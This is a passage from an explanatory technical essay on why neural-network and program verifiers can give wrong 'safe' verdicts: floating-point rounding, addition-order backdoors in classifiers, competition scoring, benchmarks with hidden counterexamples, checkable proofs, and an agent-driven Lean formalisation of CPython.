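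1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that no permitted change alters its label.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that comes closest to altering the label.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and keep those that push the real network closer to a mistake.

The test used 64 images on each of five PyTorch implementations of the same networks. In 82 of the 320 cases, the network misclassified an image that the verifier had ruled out as a counterexample. The least accurate implementation, which uses a shortcut to multiply faster, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. Each of the others failed in 8 to 18.

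CROWN, a looser verifier, resisted this attack better because its wider enclosures acted as a safety margin. It proved 29 of the 32 original pictures of digits robust, but its enclosures were too wide to prove any of the darkened ones, which were closer cases. When Jia and Rinard could also choose the network's weights, however, they fooled CROWN on all five implementations.

### Backdoors that depend on the computer

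An attacker who controls the weights can do far more damage. Suppose someone changes the running example to compute

> gap(x, y) + 5000 × (1 − d), where d = 2^53 + 1 − 2^53

In exact arithmetic, d is 1, so the extra term is zero and the function is still safe. A computer that adds 64-bit floats from left to right gets d = 0. Every output then rises by 5000, and every permitted input is a counterexample.

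Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built backdoors of this kind into a handwritten-digit classifier. The classifier was right 98.11% of the time when a backdoor was inactive and 0.11% of the time when it was active. One backdoor depended on the order of addition and was active in five of eight combinations of library, hardware and batch size. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, it was active when the network processed images one at a time and inactive when it processed them ten at a time.

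Theoretical soundness concerns a network's exact output, while practical soundness concerns every output the deployed network might produce. Tests covered eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none was practically sound. All ten configurations missed a backdoor triggered by the difference between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers and another triggered by a rare order of addition. The second backdoor stayed inactive in all eight environments.

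Even a verifier that rounds carefully can miss the result that the deployed computer returns. Lemesle and colleagues explain that PyRAT can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, though only on an ordinary processor, and users can turn this off for speed. For `big + 1 - big`, this rounding gives the interval from 0 to 2, which includes both results that a computer could return. For `big - big + 1`, it gives exactly 1. Both intervals contain the true sum, but if the verifier uses the second order and the deployed computer uses the first, the computer returns 0, which is outside the verifier's interval.

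According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is practically sound if the computer always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. A proof would then apply only to one deployment. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed steps, so that the computer can round away any error. They warn against verifying a slightly larger input set instead, because nothing guarantees the margin is large enough.

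All these failures involved an adversary who chose the inputs or the weights. Without an adversary, real and floating-point arithmetic seldom lead to different verdicts, at least on the problems with known counterexamples that Manino and colleagues checked. Rounding is unlikely to matter to a team that trained its own network and proved that its outputs stay well within the limit. A proof in real arithmetic protects someone much less when they are deciding whether to trust a network from a stranger.

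### Wrong verdicts in competition

Rounding also makes it hard to tell which verifiers are wrong. At the 2025 neural network verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another. So they scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed the unsafe set by up to 10⁻⁶.

| Tool | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, with tolerance | Accepted "safe" verdicts, no tolerance | Accepted "safe" verdicts, with tolerance |
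|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |

For each tool, the number of errors rises by exactly as much as the number of accepted "safe" verdicts falls, so all the extra errors are "safe" verdicts that the organisers accepted under one rule and rejected under the other.

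Some of those verdicts may have been right. Suppose outputs of 1000.000001 or more were unsafe in the running example. The function never exceeds 1000, so "safe" would be correct. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, however, x = 1000 and y = 0 would count as a counterexample, and a tool that had answered the original question correctly would lose points.

The error counts therefore include real bugs, close cases like this one, and SobolBox's "safe" verdicts, which are based on sampling rather than proof. The organisers' label for the count also covers "unsafe" verdicts given without a counterexample.

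In 2026 the organisers changed the rule. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the limits, and that the organisers compute its output with fixed versions of the software. If the output misses the unsafe set by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's "safe" verdict. The reference software also rounds, so the closest cases still depend on how it computes them.

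Under this rule, α,β-CROWN and CORA had one error each in the regular track, nnenum had 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that made the tool write invalid counterexamples. Anyone can catch that kind of error by running the network on the input, but a wrong "safe" verdict comes with no input to check.

### Testing the verifiers

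The competition exposes a wrong "safe" verdict only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou returned "safe" on every problem in a benchmark of image-recognition transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The verdicts later proved unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, retell this episode and offer a remedy: problems with counterexamples that only the benchmark's designers know. Most verifiers begin with a quick gradient search, so a counterexample must survive that search to test the rest of the verifier. The designers hide one as follows:

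1. Choose an input and a random point near the edge of the permitted changes around it.
2. Train the network to give that point the wrong label, but only by a small margin.
3. At the same time, run gradient searches for other mistakes and train the network to correct them.
4. Attack the finished network with a much stronger search, and keep the problem only if the planted counterexample stays hidden.

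The two training goals conflict, because correcting the network at nearby points tends to correct it at the planted point too. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, moving each input value by less than 0.001 was typically enough to turn a planted counterexample back into a correctly labelled input. The benchmark has 26 small networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It also includes ordinary problems, so developers can't assume that every answer is "unsafe".

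The benchmark exposed false proofs by three verifiers. The 2023 version of Marabou returned "safe" on 29 problems with planted counterexamples. Its developers suspect that the error comes from its connection to an optimisation program, but nobody has found the exact cause.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each returned "safe" on 10 of the 20 planted problems with average pooling. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across an image and averages the values inside it. Both tools compute bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. That was false for these networks. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

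The two tools shared the faulty code, so their agreement was weak evidence on these problems. A verifier that computes its bounds with different software would provide a better second check.

The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark is built from logical formulas with known answers, so it can detect both wrong verdicts of safe and wrong verdicts of unsafe. But all its networks have a single hidden layer of the same simple type, so it could not have revealed the average-pooling bug.

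Dijkstra's argument applies to verifiers as well. They are programs, and passing a benchmark doesn't show that they have no bugs.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can instead supply evidence for each "safe" verdict. In the running example, the evidence could be a proof with two cases. If x is at least y, the output is x − y, and an unsafe output would require three inequalities to hold together:

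> x − y > 1200
>
> x ≤ 1000
>
> −y ≤ 0

Adding the last two gives x − y ≤ 1000, which contradicts the first. The other case is the same with x and y exchanged. A checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that each addition leads to a contradiction. It doesn't need a record of how the verifier found the cases.

Larger proofs work the same way. The proof is a tree that splits on neuron states, and each final case has a list of multipliers, one per equation, that combine the equations and limits into a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that if rounding leads the verifier to a wrong "safe" verdict, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

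These proofs can be enormous, because the number of cases can double with every neuron the verifier splits. A short proof may not exist. A method that always produced one would show that NP equals coNP, which is an open question in complexity theory. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that recording a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) develops ways to shrink proofs so that they take less time to check.

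The checker also has to be reliable. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors of its own. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, along with proofs of the mathematics behind the checker. The replacement doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

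PICID writes its proofs in a standard format for SMT solvers, and an independent program called Carcara checks them. Carcara uses exact arithmetic and has much less code than PICID, although nobody has formally verified it. Isac and colleagues report that over 99% of PICID's proofs passed. PICID returned one unsound result, and the proof mechanism identified the steps that could have caused it.

Even a checked proof doesn't rule out every error. PICID's proofs don't cover the preprocessing that turns the network into equations, so an error there could go unnoticed. They also assume exact arithmetic, so a correct proof about the backdoored version of `gap` wouldn't guarantee safety on a computer that gets d = 0. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs for "safe" verdicts, but only a handful of network verifiers can produce them.

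### Does the model match the language?

A verifier for Python code has its own model of how Python behaves, and that model can be wrong. ESBMC's constant square root, described earlier, is one example.

The same verifier can give different verdicts on the same program when the model changes. When Manino and colleagues gave PeSCo one library's C code for mathematical functions, its false "safe" verdicts rose from 10 to 27.

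Python has no complete written definition to compare a model with. In practice, the language is whatever CPython does, the program that runs almost all Python code. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, set AI agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 to write that definition in Lean. Each function goes through four steps:

1. An agent copies the function into Lean line by line, including its error messages and odd cases.
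2. It runs the copy and real Python on at least 50,000 difficult inputs. Any disagreement means that the copy is wrong.
3. It proves something about the copy that should always be true. If the statement turns out to be false, it proves that instead.
4. A second agent compares the work with the original and tries to break it.

One of the functions counts the numbers in a `range`. For example, `range(0, 10, 3)` contains 0, 3, 6 and 9, and CPython computes the count as 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4. The C code uses machine integers that wrap around at 2^64, so the Lean copy does too. CPython has a slower version for very large numbers. The agents proved that both versions, and the code that chooses between them, always give the correct count.

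By 9 November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed the final review. The project had covered 16% of CPython, including 35% of the built-in types, 10% of the interpreter's core and 9% of the standard library. It had produced 613,318 lines of Lean and 18,898 theorems and lemmas.

The work also led to 418 bug reports about Python itself. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory from ordinary Python code. A verifier that models Python exactly as the manual describes could still be wrong about a program that triggers one of these bugs. `gap` is at little risk because it only subtracts, adds and compares whole numbers. Code that relies on rare behaviour, such as changing a dictionary while Python is searching it, is at greater risk.

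A theorem can be true of the copy but false of real Python. In the copy of the code that writes data in the JSON format, requests for memory always succeed. Real computers can run out of memory, but the 50,000 test inputs hadn't exposed this difference. Andrews and Zhang therefore also test each accepted statement against real Python, and they found several valid theorems that were false of the real program.

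When that happens, the reviewer withdraws the function and everything that relied on it. In the file that implements Python's enumerations, the number of accepted functions rose to 35 of 39 after three reviews, fell to 29 after seven and reached 37 after nine. Acceptance means nobody has yet found a mismatch, so the evidence that the copy matches the original still comes from testing and review.

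### What a weak property lets through

In the project's first attempt, the agents had to copy every function and prove at least one thing about each. They did so, and every proof was correct. A separate review then rejected more than half of the functions it examined, and in one file it accepted only 21%. Many of the theorems were too weak to matter. For example, "if this function returns a number, the number is at least zero" is also true of a function that always crashes.

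The reviewer now asks of every theorem whether a broken version of the function could satisfy it too. The same test works on the running example:

| Version of `gap` | "If it returns, the output is at most 1200" | "It always returns the distance between x and y" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | passes | passes |
| Always crashes | passes | fails |
| Always returns 0 | passes | fails |
| Returns 1 too much | passes | fails |
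| `gap_buggy` | fails | fails |

Nearly all the examples so far have used the first property, and three of the four broken versions satisfy it, so a verdict of "safe" does not mean that the code is correct. The property may still be the right one if a larger output would damage a machine and a smaller one would only be unhelpful, because the engineer then needs exactly this guarantee.

The broken versions serve the same purpose as the mutations that Ravi and Coblenz used to grade tests. Before starting a long proof, an engineer can write a few plausible wrong versions and check that they violate the property. This takes little time, but it catches only the mistakes that someone thinks to try.

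To prove a better theorem, the agents often had to go back and make the model more realistic, for instance by allowing a user's code to raise an error halfway through a function. In the file that implements Python's types, the reviewer accepted none of the 142 functions at first and 135 after five reviews.

Lean can't check whether a theorem is worth proving, so an agent or a person has to decide. When nobody can write a property as a formula, even a good reviewer can only compare one substitute for it with another.

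### Inputs outside the input set

The proof about `gap` covers inputs from 0 to 1000. If a faulty sensor sends x = 3000 and y = 0, the output is 3000, even though the proof is correct.

The program can check its own inputs:

```python
def guarded_gap(x, y):
    if not (0 <= x <= 1000 and 0 <= y <= 1000):
        raise ValueError("outside the verified range")
    return gap(x, y)
```

The form of the check matters because floating-point numbers include NaN ("not a number"), a special value that results from undefined calculations. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so the code above rejects it, but a check written as `if x < 0 or x > 1000` would let it through. The program also needs a safe response when it rejects an input, because a controller can't just stop in the middle of a flight.

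Such checks work well when the inputs are physical quantities. Lemesle and colleagues contrast networks that process images with the aircraft networks, whose inputs include distances and speeds with obvious limits. An engineer might want to prove a property for every picture that contains a pedestrian, but nobody knows how to define that set. Verifiers therefore check only small neighbourhoods around particular pictures, and a new photograph will almost never fall inside one.

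The neighbourhoods can be very small. Ladner and colleagues report that, in a competition benchmark for indoor robots, the proofs cover ranges as small as a hundredth of a millimetre of camera movement and 0.00025 degrees of rotation. A moving robot would leave that range almost immediately.

For controllers, a proof can sometimes show that the inputs stay inside the set. Ladner and colleagues describe cersyve, a benchmark of nine control tasks with two to six state variables each. Its input set is the whole bounded range of states rather than a neighbourhood around a few examples. One of its two properties requires the system to stay inside a set of safe states once it enters, like the inductive invariant for the car in its lane. Proving this removes the need to assume that the inputs stay inside the set, but the proof still assumes that the formulas for how the system moves are accurate.

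### Which premises does testing avoid?

A property-based test runs the real function in the real interpreter. It uses neither a model of Python nor a verifier, so its result doesn't depend on either being correct. The testing library can have bugs, and a faulty generator might skip the inputs that would fail, but a developer can confirm any reported failure by rerunning the function on the same input.

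Testing avoids the premise about arithmetic only if the test runs on the same hardware as the deployed program, with the same libraries and batch size. The first test would fail on a computer where the backdoor in `gap` is active, but a million tests could pass on a different computer. Szász and colleagues attach the same condition to searches for counterexamples in networks. Even repeating the same test may give a different result if the order of addition changes from run to run.

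The other two premises apply to testing as well as to proof. A weak property accepts the same broken versions whether Hypothesis tests it or ESBMC proves it. The strategy `st.integers(0, 1000)` excludes the faulty sensor reading of 3000, just as a verifier's input limits do. Developers can partly compensate by running the test on inputs recorded from real use, which may include values nobody expected.

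Unlike a proof, a passed test shows that a program is safe only if we also assume that the untried inputs behave like the tried ones. For `gap_buggy`, that assumption fails at two points in a million.
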